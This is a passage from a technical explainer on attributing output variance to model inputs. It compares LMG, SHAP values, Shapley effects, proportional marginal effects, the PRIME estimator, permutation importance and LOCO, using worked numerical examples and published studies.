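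Suppose a regression of house prices has an R² of 0.60 with floor area alone, 0.40 with the number of bathrooms alone and 0.65 with both. Floor area adds 0.60 to R² if it enters first and 0.25 if it enters second, so its LMG share is the average, 0.425. The share for bathrooms is 0.225, and the two shares add up to 0.65. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, explain the result as halving an overlap. Here the overlap is the 0.35 of the variance that either input could explain, and each input gets 0.175.

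If the inputs are jointly normal and the true relationship is linear, dividing the LMG shares by R² gives the Shapley effects of the regression's predictions. Otherwise the rescaled shares and the Shapley effects can differ, because the closed index is based on predicting the output with any function of the known inputs, not only linear ones.

LMG requires a regression for every group of inputs, which is over a million regressions for twenty inputs. Johnson indices, which Jeff Johnson introduced in 2000 under the name relative weights, need only one matrix decomposition. The analyst replaces the inputs with an equal number of uncorrelated variables that are as close to them as possible, then regresses the outcome on these. Each new variable accounts for its own part of R², and the analyst divides that part among the original inputs in proportion to their squared correlations with the new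 variable. The result equals LMG for two inputs but can differ for more.

### SHAP values divide one prediction

SHAP values, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, use the same rule to divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction, instead of the variance. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) note that a value function tied to one instance explains an individual prediction, while one based on the variance gives an input's importance over the whole dataset. Another score, called SAGE, divides the model's predictive accuracy.

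For an older emergency patient, the hospital model predicts a stay of 12 days, 6 more than the overall mean. The average prediction is 8 days given only the patient's age and 9 given only the admission type. Age therefore adds 2 days if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 2.5 days. The value for admission type is 3.5 days. For a younger emergency patient, the model predicts 6 days, which equals the overall mean. Age has a SHAP value of −2.5 days for this patient and admission type has +2.5, so both inputs affect the prediction, but their effects cancel.

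Analysts often summarise SHAP values by averaging their absolute values over the data. In this example the averages are 2 days for age and 3 for admission type, a split of 40% to 60%, whereas the Shapley effects are 32% and 68%. Squaring the SHAP values before averaging gives 4.25 and 9.25, which add up to 13.5, not the full variance of 14. The difference of 0.5 is twice the covariance between the two sets of SHAP values, which are correlated because each contains half of the interaction.

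SHAP and Shapley effects also often treat correlated inputs differently. Much SHAP software fills in the unknown inputs independently of the known ones, so an input that the model never uses gets a value of zero for every prediction. Shapley effects instead use the distribution of the unknown inputs given the known ones.

### Credit for inputs the model does not use

This leads to the main objection to Shapley effects. Suppose the model is $Y = X_1$, and $X_2$ is an unused input that has a correlation of r with $X_1$, both being normally distributed with a variance of 1. If $X_2$ comes first, it explains $r^2$ of the variance and $X_1$ adds the remaining $1 - r^2$. If $X_1$ comes first, it explains everything. The averages are

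$$\mathrm{Sh}_1 = 1 - \frac{r^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Sh}_2 = \frac{r^2}{2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5 the unused input gets 12.5% of the variance, at 0.9 it gets 40.5%, and at 1 it gets half.

The dummy condition does not prevent this, because it gives a zero share only to an input that adds nothing to any group, and $X_2$ adds $r^2$ to the empty group. The game is defined without reference to whether the model's formula contains $X_2$.

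If a lender's score depends only on income, and postcode is strongly associated with income, postcode can have a large Shapley effect. This doesn't mean that the lender scores people by postcode, and changing only the postcode in a few applications would show that the score stays the same. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, name this as a limitation that has led to new indices, including proportional marginal effects, which give zero to an input the model doesn't use.

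### Dilution among redundant inputs

Correlation can also make an important input look unimportant. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider an outcome that equals $\beta X_1$ plus noise, where $X_1$ has variance 1. Before dividing by the total variance, the Shapley value of $X_1$ is $\beta^2$ if the other inputs are independent of it, but $\beta^2/d$ if all $d$ inputs are identical. With 100 identical inputs, each gets 1% of the explained variance, and a reader could conclude that none of them matters.

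Redundant inputs can reverse a ranking. In the model $Y = 2X_1 + X_2$, with independent inputs of equal variance, $X_1$ has a Shapley effect of 80% and $X_2$ has 20%. Adding four exact copies of $X_1$ to the dataset, without changing the model, reduces the effect of $X_1$ to 16%, and each copy also gets 16%. $X_2$ still has 20%, so it now ranks first.

The weld study may contain a milder case. Three of the grain orientations had correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with one another and effects of 6% to 8% each. Together they accounted for about a fifth of the variance, roughly as much as each of the two highest-ranked inputs. An analyst can treat such correlated inputs as a single player, which restores the 80% in the example with copies, but has to decide which inputs to group.

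Iooss and Prieur present Shapley effects as a solution to the problems that correlation causes. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that the effects divide the shared information among the correlated inputs, but question whether this solves anything. They prefer to divide the variance lost when an input is dropped by the variance of the part of that input that the others cannot predict. In a linear model, this ratio is the squared coefficient. If inputs are identical, it becomes zero divided by zero, and Verdinelli and Wasserman consider it sensible to conclude that the importance of each one cannot be estimated. They accept that the correct answer here is "a matter of opinion".

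### The case for equal credit

Owen and Prieur prove that if each of two inputs determines the other exactly, the two have the same Shapley effect, whatever the model's formula. In their extreme example, $f = 10^6x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 10^6x_2$, the first term is a trillion times larger than the second, yet each input gets 50% of the variance. They consider this equal division reasonable because knowing either input is enough to calculate the output.

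An input can also deserve credit without appearing in the formula. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (Hirono and Goda, 2026) includes a flood model in which two uncertain parameters determine the distribution of the river's flow. The formula for the water level contains the flow but not the parameters. In the version with more uncertain parameters, each of these two had an estimated Shapley effect of about 0.9% of the variance, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. A share of zero would be misleading, because learning these parameters makes the water level more predictable.

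The defence is strongest for exact copies, where no amount of data could show which one the output depends on. It is weaker for the proxy with a correlation of 0.9, because $X_1$ determines the output while $X_2$ explains only 81% of its variance. The two inputs therefore do not carry the same information, and anyone who can query the model can tell that it uses only $X_1$. Shapley effects are thus better suited to describing which inputs are associated with differences in the output than to finding which inputs the model uses.

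### Reducing the number of groups

Computing the effects exactly requires the closed index of every group of inputs, and d inputs form $2^d - 1$ groups. Going through every possible order of the inputs is even slower, because ten inputs have 3,628,800 orders. *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* (2018) reports that this took more than ten minutes for ten inputs, even with a linear model and exact formulas in place of sampling.

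Song and colleagues therefore sample the orders at random. For each position in each order, their algorithm estimates the remaining variance from only three model runs. These estimates are very noisy, but the noise averages out over many orders. Song and colleagues showed that, for a given number of runs, sampling more orders is better than estimating each variance more precisely. Sampling m orders requires 3m(d − 1) runs, plus a separate sample for the total variance. In the weld study, 10,000 orders required 300,000 runs and gave 95% confidence intervals about 4 percentage points wide. The simulation was too slow for this, so Iooss and Prieur ran it 500 times and used a surrogate model for the rest.

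*A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) gives a way to estimate the Shapley effects of all inputs at once. When the inputs are independent, the analyst draws two random rows and replaces the values in one with those of the other, one input at a time in random order. The calculation below uses the two rows from the earlier pick-freeze example and the order $X_3$, $X_2$, $X_1$.

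| Row | Output | Half the squared change from the start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (1, 2, −1) | 2 | 0 | |
| Replace $X_3$: (1, 2, 1) | 6 | 8 | 8 for $X_3$ |
| Replace $X_2$: (1, 0.5, 1) | 3 | 0.5 | −7.5 for $X_2$ |
| Replace $X_1$: (−1, 0.5, 1) | −1 | 4.5 | 4 for $X_1$ |

Half the squared change estimates the variance that remains when we know only the inputs not yet replaced. Song and colleagues proved that dividing this remaining variance gives the same Shapley effects as dividing the explained variance. A single order can produce a negative gain, as here for $X_2$, but over many orders the average gains approach 4, 1.5 and 0.5. These are the effects in the earlier table multiplied by the variance of 6. Each order takes d + 1 queries, or 4 in this example.

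For a moderate number of inputs, Plischke and colleagues estimate the closed index of each group once instead of sampling orders. They then split these indices into a separate contribution for each group, using the same alternating sums as in the functional ANOVA, and divide each contribution equally among the group's members. This needs about $2^d$ blocks of model runs instead of $d! \times d$. For ten inputs, that is 1,024 blocks instead of about 36 million. A test function with 15 inputs took about 30 seconds on a desktop computer. In the same time, an improved version of the method that goes through every order had completed less than 1% of its work. Plischke and colleagues put the limit at about 20 inputs for a model that takes almost no time to run. With 1,000 rows per block, 20 inputs require about a billion queries, which would take 12 days at a millisecond each.

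For models with more inputs, Monteiro and colleagues list several ideas from machine learning, such as using quasi-random sequences to spread the sampled orders more evenly, or using a random forest to choose which groups to evaluate.

### Sampling correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, swapping in values from an independent row no longer works. The analyst instead needs to draw new values conditional on the inputs held fixed, and to do this for many different groups of inputs.

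If only stored data are available, the nearest-neighbour method described earlier for total indices can replace these draws. Bachoc, one of the method's developers, also recommends adjusting each group's share of the sampling budget.

Hirono and Goda study cases where the analyst can draw complete rows but can't redraw arbitrary groups of inputs with the rest held fixed. In their flood model, it is easy to draw the parameters first and then a flow, but hard to fix a flow and redraw the parameters that could have produced it. A standard solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which changes a row in small random steps until its distribution approaches the required one, but stopping after a limited number of steps leaves a bias. Hirono and Goda run a second chain one step behind the first, using the same random numbers, until the two meet. Adding up the differences between the chains before they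 meet removes the bias on average.

In a test with eight inputs and a known output variance of 3.371, the uncorrected method would average 3.278 no matter how many times the analyst repeated it, while the corrected method gave 3.370. Hirono and Goda also use the same random numbers for successive groups in an order, so much of the noise cancels when they subtract one group's value from the next. This reduced the variance of the estimates by about 60% to 78% in the flood model and a model of a two-phase material. However, with the same number of model runs, the uncorrected method was as accurate as the corrected one in one version of the flood model and more accurate in the other. In the eight-input test, drawing directly from the conditional distributions was more efficient than the corrected method.

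Monteiro and colleagues developed a method for models with more than ten correlated inputs and a yes-or-no output, such as whether a system fails. It needs only the input distribution and a sample of failures, with no further model runs. If a group of inputs has the same distribution among failures as among all cases, knowing those inputs does not help predict failure and their closed index is zero. The more the two distributions differ, the larger the index. The method estimates the distributions among failures, calculates the closed indices from them and averages the gains over sampled orders. Its accuracy depends on how well it estimates a distribution over many inputs from a limited number of failures.

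## Proportional marginal effects: giving unused inputs no share

An input that a model does not use can have a large Shapley effect if it is correlated with an input the model does use. Proportional marginal effects (PME) divide up the same output variance using a different rule, which gives unused inputs no share. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) introduced PME for models of any form, building on an older measure for linear regression.

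### Dividing the overlap in proportion

Barry Feldman proposed the regression measure, PMVD (proportional marginal variance decomposition), in 2005. The house price example shows how it differs from LMG. Floor area and the number of bathrooms together gave an R² of 0.65. Dropping floor area would lower this by 0.25 and dropping bathrooms by 0.05, and each input's share includes that amount. The other 0.35 is the overlap, which LMG splits equally between the two inputs.

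PMVD divides the overlap in the ratio 25 to 5, so floor area gets another 0.292 and bathrooms another 0.058. Their final shares are 0.542 and 0.108, compared with 0.425 and 0.225 under LMG.

PME apply this rule to the variance of a model's output. What an input keeps for itself is its total index. For two inputs,

$$\mathrm{PME}_1 = T_1 + \frac{T_1}{T_1+T_2}\,(1 - T_1 - T_2) = \frac{T_1}{T_1+T_2}.$$

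In a linear model with two inputs, these shares are proportional to each input's squared coefficient times its variance, at any correlation short of a perfect one. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, derives this result for PMVD and warns that it does not extend to three or more inputs. For $Y = 2X_1 + X_2$ with equal variances, the PME are therefore 80% and 20%. The Shapley effects are also 80% and 20% when the inputs are independent, but 53% and 47% at a correlation of 0.9.

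The proportional rule does not always give the stronger input a larger share than the Shapley effects do. In the hospital example with independent inputs, the total indices are 5/14 for age and 10/14 for admission type. They add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction, so the remainder is negative and reduces the stronger input's share more. The PME are 33% and 67%, while the Shapley effects are 32% and 68%. Herin and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of the Ishigami function, where $X_3$, which acts only through its interaction with $X_1$, has a larger PME than Shapley effect.

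### The recursive formula

With more inputs, the calculation starts from single inputs and works up to larger groups. Let $T_A$ be the total index of a group A, which is the share of variance left when every input outside A is known. Then

$$R(\varnothing) = 1, \qquad R(A) = \frac{T_A}{\sum_{j \in A} 1/R(A \setminus \{j\})}, \qquad \mathrm{PME}_i = \frac{R(D)}{R(D \setminus \{i\})},$$

where D is the set of all inputs and $A \setminus \{j\}$ is the group A without input j. For a single input, R is just its total index. For two inputs, $R(D) = T_1T_2/(T_1+T_2)$, and dividing by $R(\{2\}) = T_2$ gives the formula above.

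Game theorists call the result the proportional value. It is the only division in which the shares add up to the whole and, for any two inputs in any group, including either one multiplies the other's share by the same factor. Replacing this second condition with the requirement that including either one changes the other's share by the same amount gives Shapley's rule.

Like the Shapley effect, the proportional value is an average over the orders in which the inputs can be learned, but it weights the orders unequally. It gives the most weight to orders whose early inputs leave little variance unexplained. Grömping calculates the weights for a regression with coefficients of 4, 1 and 0.3 and correlations of 0.5 between neighbouring inputs. The order from the largest coefficient to the smallest gets 83% of the weight, whereas Shapley's rule gives each of the six orders 17%.

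### Why the group values are total indices

Shapley effects are the same whether the value of a group is its closed index or its total index, but proportional values depend on this choice. Closed indices would defeat their purpose by giving unused inputs a share. If $Y = X_1$ and the unused $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$, the closed indices of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 1 and 0.81. Dividing the variance in that ratio would give $X_2$ 45%, more than its Shapley effect of 40.5%. The total indices are 0.19 and 0, so using them gives $X_2$ nothing.

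The closed index can also be zero for an input that the model uses. In $Y = X_1 + X_1X_2$, with independent standard normal inputs, knowing $X_2$ alone does not help predict the output, so its closed index is zero, and a share proportional to that index would be zero too. The total indices are 1 for $X_1$ and 1/2 for $X_2$, which give PME of 2/3 and 1/3. Herin and colleagues show that these PME stay the same when the inputs are correlated, while the Shapley effects move from 75% for $X_1$ and 25% for $X_2$ towards an equal split as the correlation approaches 1 or −1.

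These examples reflect a general result proved by Herin and colleagues. If no input is an exact function of the others, and E is the largest group of inputs that can be left out when calculating the output, then every input in E has a PME of zero and every other input has a positive PME. The proof uses the fact that a group has a total index of zero exactly when the output can be calculated from the other inputs, for inputs drawn from the input distribution.

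A total index of zero would make the recursion divide by zero. Herin and colleagues therefore replace every zero with the same tiny positive number and take the limit as that number approaches zero. In this limit, all the weight goes to orders in which the unneeded inputs come last, when nothing is left for them to explain.

### An input with a coefficient of 0.001

Cho and Joseph compare the two measures on a model that hardly uses one of its inputs:

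$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + 0.001X_3.$$

All three inputs are normal with variance 1. $X_1$ and $X_3$ have a correlation of 0.9, and $X_2$ is independent of both. The variance of the output is 2.0018.

Both rules assign exactly 1 of this variance to $X_2$ and divide the other 1.0018 between $X_1$ and $X_3$. When all other inputs are known, the variance left from $X_1$ is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The variance left from $X_3$ is $0.19 \times 0.001^2$, which is a million times smaller. The proportional rule therefore divides the 1.0018 in the ratio of a million to one.

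| Input | Coefficient | Shapley effect | PME |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0.2977 | 0.5004 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 0.4996 | 0.4996 |
| $X_3$ | 0.001 | 0.2028 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

If an analyst in this example screens out the weak input $X_3$ before dividing the variance, its Shapley effect falls from 20% to zero and that of $X_1$ rises from 30% to 50%, although the model's output hardly depends on $X_3$. The PME barely change. When a weak input is close to the screening threshold, keeping or dropping it can therefore change the Shapley effects a great deal but the PME very little.

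### Estimates that should be zero

PME need the total index of every group, which is $2^d - 1$ values for d inputs. Shapley effects computed group by group need the same values, so an analyst can calculate both measures without further queries. Sampling a few orders makes Shapley effects feasible for larger models, but this method does not easily extend to PME. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, notes that the PMVD recursion requires every group's R² and doubts that any approximation scheme is feasible.

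When only stored data are available, nearest-neighbour estimates of the total indices are biased, and unused inputs then get positive PME. Herin and colleagues estimated Shapley effects and PME from 2,000 simulated positions of a robot arm. The inputs were the lengths of the arm's four segments and four angles, with strong dependence within each group, and the output was the distance from the shoulder to the end of the arm. The length of the first segment had a Shapley effect of 35% and a PME of 48%, and the second angle had 10% and 15%.

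The first angle appears in the formula, but it only rotates the whole arm about the shoulder, which cannot change the distance, so its true PME is zero. Its estimated PME was 4.9%, higher than the 4.2% and 2.4% for the lengths of the third and fourth segments, which do affect the distance. Herin and colleagues nevertheless found it reassuring that no input had an estimated PME of zero, since the formula contains all eight.

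Clouvel and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their analysis of an optical filter with 13 layers. The inputs were errors in the refractive index of each layer, with a correlation parameter of 0.95, and they had 1,000 runs. The Shapley effects ranged only from 5.8% to 10.9%, while the PME ranged from 2.1% to 23.4%. Dropping the seven inputs with a PME below 5% reduced the share of variance explained by a surrogate model from 99.5% to 98.8%. The same threshold on the Shapley effects would have dropped none. The result supports using PME for screening, but with inputs this strongly correlated, dropping a different seven might also have reduced accuracy only slightly. Clouvel and colleagues don't report that comparison.

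### PRIME: selecting inputs before dividing the variance

Cho and Joseph's method, PRIME (proportional inclusive marginal effects), appeared in October 2026. It estimates PME from records of inputs and a noisy outcome, so it describes the relationship in the data rather than a particular trained model. An analyst could also apply it to a model's stored predictions, which usually contain no noise.

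PRIME first selects inputs, starting with a few chosen by linear regression. It then adds inputs one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the unexplained variance, and stops when the best reduction is too small to distinguish from random variation. Finally, it drops any selected input whose removal increases the unexplained variance by no more than random variation would.

All these comparisons require estimating the variance left when a group of inputs is known. The usual nearest-neighbour estimate is inflated because neighbouring rows still differ slightly in their inputs. PRIME fits a small linear regression to each set of neighbours and uses the residual variance instead. For the curve $u + u^2$ between −0.1 and 0.1, this removes more than 99% of the inflation.

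The next step corrects for noise, which leaves some variance in the outcome even when all the useful inputs are known. Without the correction, noise would add the same amount to every group's total index, and unused inputs would get positive values. PRIME estimates the noise variance as the variance left when all the selected inputs are known, subtracts it from every group's total index, and sets negative results to zero. It also adjusts the total indices so that adding an input to a group never lowers the group's index.

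PRIME then runs the recursion on the selected inputs and assigns zero to the rest. With five of ten inputs selected, it evaluates 32 groups instead of 1,024. Cho and Joseph prove that keeping some unneeded inputs does not change the true shares, provided there is a unique smallest set of inputs sufficient to predict the average outcome.

### Tests on the Friedman function

Cho and Joseph tested PRIME on a standard benchmark, the Friedman function:

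$$Y = 10\sin(\pi X_1X_2) + 20(X_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10X_4 + 5X_5 + \text{noise}.$$

They added five unused inputs, $X_6$ to $X_{10}$, each a proxy for one of the first five. All ten inputs were uniform between 0 and 1, and the correlation parameter between each used input and its proxy was 0, 0.5 or 0.9. They generated 30 datasets for every combination of correlation and sample size.

The table gives the average error, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares. An error of 0.10 typically means about 10% of the variance was assigned to the wrong inputs. The last column is for the PME estimator in the R package *sensitivity*, with its own noise correction.

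| Correlation parameter | Rows | PRIME | PRIME without selection | Existing estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.644 |
| 0 | 200 | 0.067 | 0.104 | 0.428 |
| 0 | 500 | 0.047 | 0.080 | 0.741 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.107 | 0.143 | 0.404 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.398 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.047 | 0.072 | 0.294 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.103 | 0.134 | 0.748 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.083 | 0.109 | 0.773 |
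| 0.9 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.843 |

Even without selecting inputs, PRIME is far more accurate than the existing estimator, so most of the improvement does not come from selection. The existing estimator subtracts the noise but allows total indices to be negative. The recursion adds up the reciprocals of these indices, and when positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the shares become very large in either direction. With 100 rows and a correlation parameter of 0.9, individual shares ranged from −2.6 to 3.8. Cho and Joseph used version 1.27.1 of the package, and R-universe's *NEWS* (2026) lists version 1.31.0 from February 2026, so the current estimator may behave differently.

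With 200 rows and a correlation parameter of 0.5, replacing the local regressions with plain averages over the same neighbours raised the error from 0.094 to 0.440. The test of the noise correction was easy, however, because noise made up only 4% of the outcome's variance.

Cho and Joseph also calculated PME and Shapley effects from the same estimates of the total indices, so only the division rule differed. At a correlation parameter of 0.9, the five proxies together have a true Shapley effect of 37% and a true PME of zero. With 500 rows, their estimated Shapley effects added up to 38% and their estimated PME added up to 1.2%.

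PRIME can give a zero share to an input that the function uses. In further tests with 500 rows and up to 500 inputs, Cho and Joseph used three engineering functions that depend on six, seven and eight inputs. PRIME never selected all the relevant inputs. With 500 inputs, it typically selected four, four and five. The errors in the shares were only 0.01 to 0.02, because the inputs it missed explain little of the variance.

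### The strength of concrete

Cho and Joseph analysed a real dataset of 1,030 measurements of the compressive strength of concrete. The inputs were the age of the concrete and the amounts of its ingredients, with the amount of water replaced by the water-to-binder ratio, which engineers know to be important for strength. This ratio is the weight of water divided by the combined weight of cement, slag and fly ash. Cho and Joseph repeated each analysis on 100 random subsets of 824 measurements.

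The methods disagreed about the ratio:

- PRIME ranked the ratio and age as the two most important inputs, with cement third.
- The existing PME estimator ranked age first and cement second, and usually gave the ratio little importance.
- FIRST-SHAP, which selects inputs and then computes their Shapley effects, gave results that Cho and Joseph considered good, except that fly ash ranked above cement.
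- Average absolute SHAP values from boosted trees had the same top three as PRIME but gave every other input some importance too.

Cho and Joseph criticize the existing estimator for ranking the ratio low, which contradicts engineering knowledge. That estimator also produced negative shares in all 100 subsets, which is a stronger reason to distrust it. PRIME's agreement with engineers is encouraging, but nobody knows the true shares for these data. PRIME's estimates were also less stable than the subsets suggest. The ratio's median share across the subsets was 45.5%, and half the subsets gave between 43.8% and 47.8%. The full dataset gave it only 38.5% and ranked age first at 51.3%.

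Prediction error also supports the selection. A nearest-neighbour predictor had about 13% less error when it used only the inputs PRIME selected, typically five of the eight, than when it used all eight.

### Copies and inputs that determine one another

PME still dilute importance among exact copies of an input. In the earlier example of $Y = 2X_1 + X_2$ with four copies of $X_1$ added, each of the five identical inputs has a PME of 16%, the same as its Shapley effect, and $X_2$ again ranks first with 20%. If the copies were very slightly noisy, $X_1$ would get the full 80% and the copies nothing, so a tiny change in the data can greatly change the shares.

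Estimates are also unstable near this point, because when two inputs are almost identical, both total indices are close to zero and the division between the inputs depends on the ratio of two tiny estimates. This is consistent with Grömping's finding, cited by Coleman, that PMVD has wider confidence intervals than LMG for correlated inputs.

PRIME's guarantee also fails when two inputs are exact copies, because either copy is enough, so there is no unique smallest sufficient set. PRIME may keep one copy and give it the whole share, while PME computed on all the inputs would split that share equally. The same problem arises whenever some inputs determine another. For example, if Cho and Joseph had kept the amount of water in the concrete data alongside the ratio, water, cement, slag, fly ash and the ratio could each have been calculated from the other four.

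Machine learning datasets often encode a categorical variable as several columns of zeros and ones. If three such columns stand for three types of housing, any two determine the third. Coleman recommends treating all the columns for one variable as a single input, which both LMG and PMVD allow.

PRIME also requires a continuous outcome. Cho and Joseph leave yes-or-no and other categorical outcomes to future work.

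### What a share of zero leaves out

Giving unused inputs no share discards information that some readers need. Grömping accepts the rule for prediction, since an input with a coefficient of zero adds nothing once the others are available, but rejects it for analysts who want to know what to change in the world. Suppose education affects both income and debt, and a credit model uses only income and debt. Education then has a PME of zero, even though better education could change many people's scores. A postcode that merely reflects income would also have a PME of zero, which would be appropriate. The data and the model can look the same in both cases, so analysts cannot distinguish them by any division of the variance.

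Proxies can also be useful without being causes. If income is missing for some applicants, a strongly correlated postcode still helps predict their scores, even though its PME is zero. In the flood model described earlier, the parameters that determine the distribution of the river's flow would also have a PME of zero, although learning them makes the water level more predictable.

Herin and colleagues therefore advise reading PME and Shapley effects together. In the example with the coefficient of 0.001, the PME near zero shows that the model barely depends on $X_3$, while the Shapley effect of 20% shows that it is still associated with the output. They recommend PME for screening and ranking inputs, and Shapley effects for surveying all inputs that might be related to the output. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* applies both to the radiation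 doses from children's medical scans and describes them as complementary, with PME giving the clearer ranking.

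## Permutation importance and other error-based scores

The variance shares in the previous sections describe a model's outputs. Many other scores used in machine learning measure how much worse the model predicts the recorded outcomes without information from one of its inputs. When the error is mean squared error, several of these scores estimate the total index, sometimes combined with other quantities.

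### Shuffling one input

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001, together with random forests. The analyst measures the model's error on a table of data, shuffles the values in one input's column, and measures the error again. The input's score is the increase in error.

Suppose that the outcome is $Y = m(X) + \varepsilon$, where m(X) is the average outcome for cases with inputs X, and ε is noise independent of the inputs. Suppose also that the model has learned m exactly. Its error before shuffling is then the variance of the noise. Shuffling input i turns the row X into X′, and the noise adds the same variance to the new error, so it cancels in the difference:

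$$\mathrm{PI}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - m(X'))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - m(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(m(X) - m(X'))^2\big].$$

X and X′ differ only in input i. If the inputs are independent, m(X) and m(X′) are two independent draws from the distribution of the output given the other inputs. The average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, so

$$\mathrm{PI}_i = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-i})\big].$$

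This is twice the unnormalised total index, which is the total index before division by the output's variance. Jansen's estimator makes the same comparison and halves the result.

In the original hospital example, shuffling age moves half the patients to the other age group, which changes their predictions by 2 days for planned admissions and 6 days for emergencies. The average squared change over all patients is therefore (4 + 36) / 4 = 10, twice the variance of 5 that remains when the admission type is known.

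If the model f has not learned m exactly, the score on new data with independent inputs becomes

$$\mathrm{PI}_i = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(m(X), f(X) \mid X_{-i})\big].$$

An overfitted model may rely on an input unrelated to the outcome. The covariance and the permutation importance are then both zero, even though the model's predictions vary with the input and its total index is therefore positive. On the training data, the permutation importance would usually be positive because the model has fitted the noise in those rows.

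### What random forest software computes

*MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) examines four software packages, each with about half a million users in 2020. The packages use three different definitions of mean decrease accuracy (MDA), another name for permutation importance. Two of these definitions test each tree on its out-of-bag rows, the rows not used to grow that tree.

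| Version | Error measured | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| Train-test | Whole forest, on separate test data | scikit-learn, randomForestSRC |
| Breiman-Cutler | Each tree on its out-of-bag rows, averaged over trees | ranger, randomForestSRC, randomForest |
| Ishwaran-Kogalur | Whole forest, on out-of-bag rows | randomForestSRC |

The randomForest package also divides the score by the standard deviation of the error differences. Bénard and colleagues consider this questionable, because the standard deviation is close to zero for an input with no influence, so dividing by it can give that input a high score.

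As the data grow, the train-test and Breiman-Cutler versions converge to the quantity derived above. The Ishwaran-Kogalur version converges to half of it when the inputs are independent. This version shuffles the input separately for each tree, so averaging the trees' predictions also averages over the shuffled values. The score then compares m(X) with its average over those values instead of its value at one random draw, so it contains the variance once instead of twice. The same input can therefore score 10 in one package and 5 in another.

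Dependent inputs cause a larger discrepancy. Given the other inputs, m(X) and m(X′) are still independent draws, but from different distributions. Their average squared difference is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference between their means:

$$\mathrm{PI}_i = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-i})\big]}_{\text{total index}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(m(X') \mid X_{-i})\big]}_{\text{marginal total index}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_{-i}] - \mathbb{E}[m(X') \mid X_{-i}]\big)^2\big]}_{\text{shift}}.$$

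All three terms are unnormalised. The marginal total index is the total index the input would have if it were independent of the others. The shift measures how far shuffling moves the average prediction for given values of the other inputs. The Ishwaran-Kogalur version converges to the total index plus the shift.

For two standard normal inputs with correlation r, the terms for $X_1$ are as follows.

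| Model | r | Total index | Marginal total index | Shift | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 + X_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $X_1 + X_2$ | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| $X_1X_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $X_1X_2$ | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 2.43 | 3.62 |

In the additive model, the shift grows by exactly as much as the total index shrinks, so the score does not change. In the product model, the shift is $3r^2$, and the score rises with correlation even though the model could do almost as well without $X_1$. Above a correlation of about 0.71, the shift is larger than the sum of the other two terms.

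Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for the shift. Whether it does harm depends on the analyst's aim. For an additive model, they consider permutation importance quite suitable for ranking all the influential inputs, because correlation does not lower an input's score. For finding a small set of inputs that predicts well, they want only the total index. Their proofs also assume that the inputs fill a box without gaps, which is not true of most real datasets, so extrapolation adds a further error there.

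### Refitting without the input

A direct way to measure what an input contributes is to train a second model without it and compare the errors. This method is known as LOCO (leave one covariate out). If both models are as accurate as possible, the second one predicts $m_{-i}(X_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-i}]$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - m_{-i}(X_{-i}))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - m(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(m(X) - m_{-i}(X_{-i}))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-i})\big].$$

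The first equality follows from writing the second model's error, $Y - m_{-i}$, as $(Y - m) + (m - m_{-i})$. The first bracket is noise, uncorrelated with any function of the inputs, so the cross term vanishes. The second equality holds because $m_{-i}$ is also the average of $m(X)$ given the other inputs.

The result is the unnormalised total index, with no factor of two and no assumption that the inputs are independent. Dividing it by the outcome's variance gives the drop in R². In the earlier house price regression, removing floor area lowered R² by 0.25, which is floor area's LOCO score for linear models.

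Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, treat this drop as a property of the population rather than of any one algorithm. They compare the accuracy of the best possible prediction from all inputs with that of the best possible prediction without the input or group of inputs in question. Accuracy can mean R², the share of correct classifications or another measure. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) starts from the same definition.

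Testing whether the importance is zero is difficult because, when it is zero, the two models' errors are nearly identical and the usual formula for a confidence interval fails. Williamson and colleagues avoid this by measuring the two errors on separate parts of the data. But the difference between the errors also includes random differences between the two sets of rows, which makes small effects harder to detect.

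### Sobol-MDA: removing an input from a forest

Refitting is slow when there are many inputs. Bénard and colleagues designed the Sobol-MDA to estimate the total index from a single forest by ignoring every split on the input being scored.

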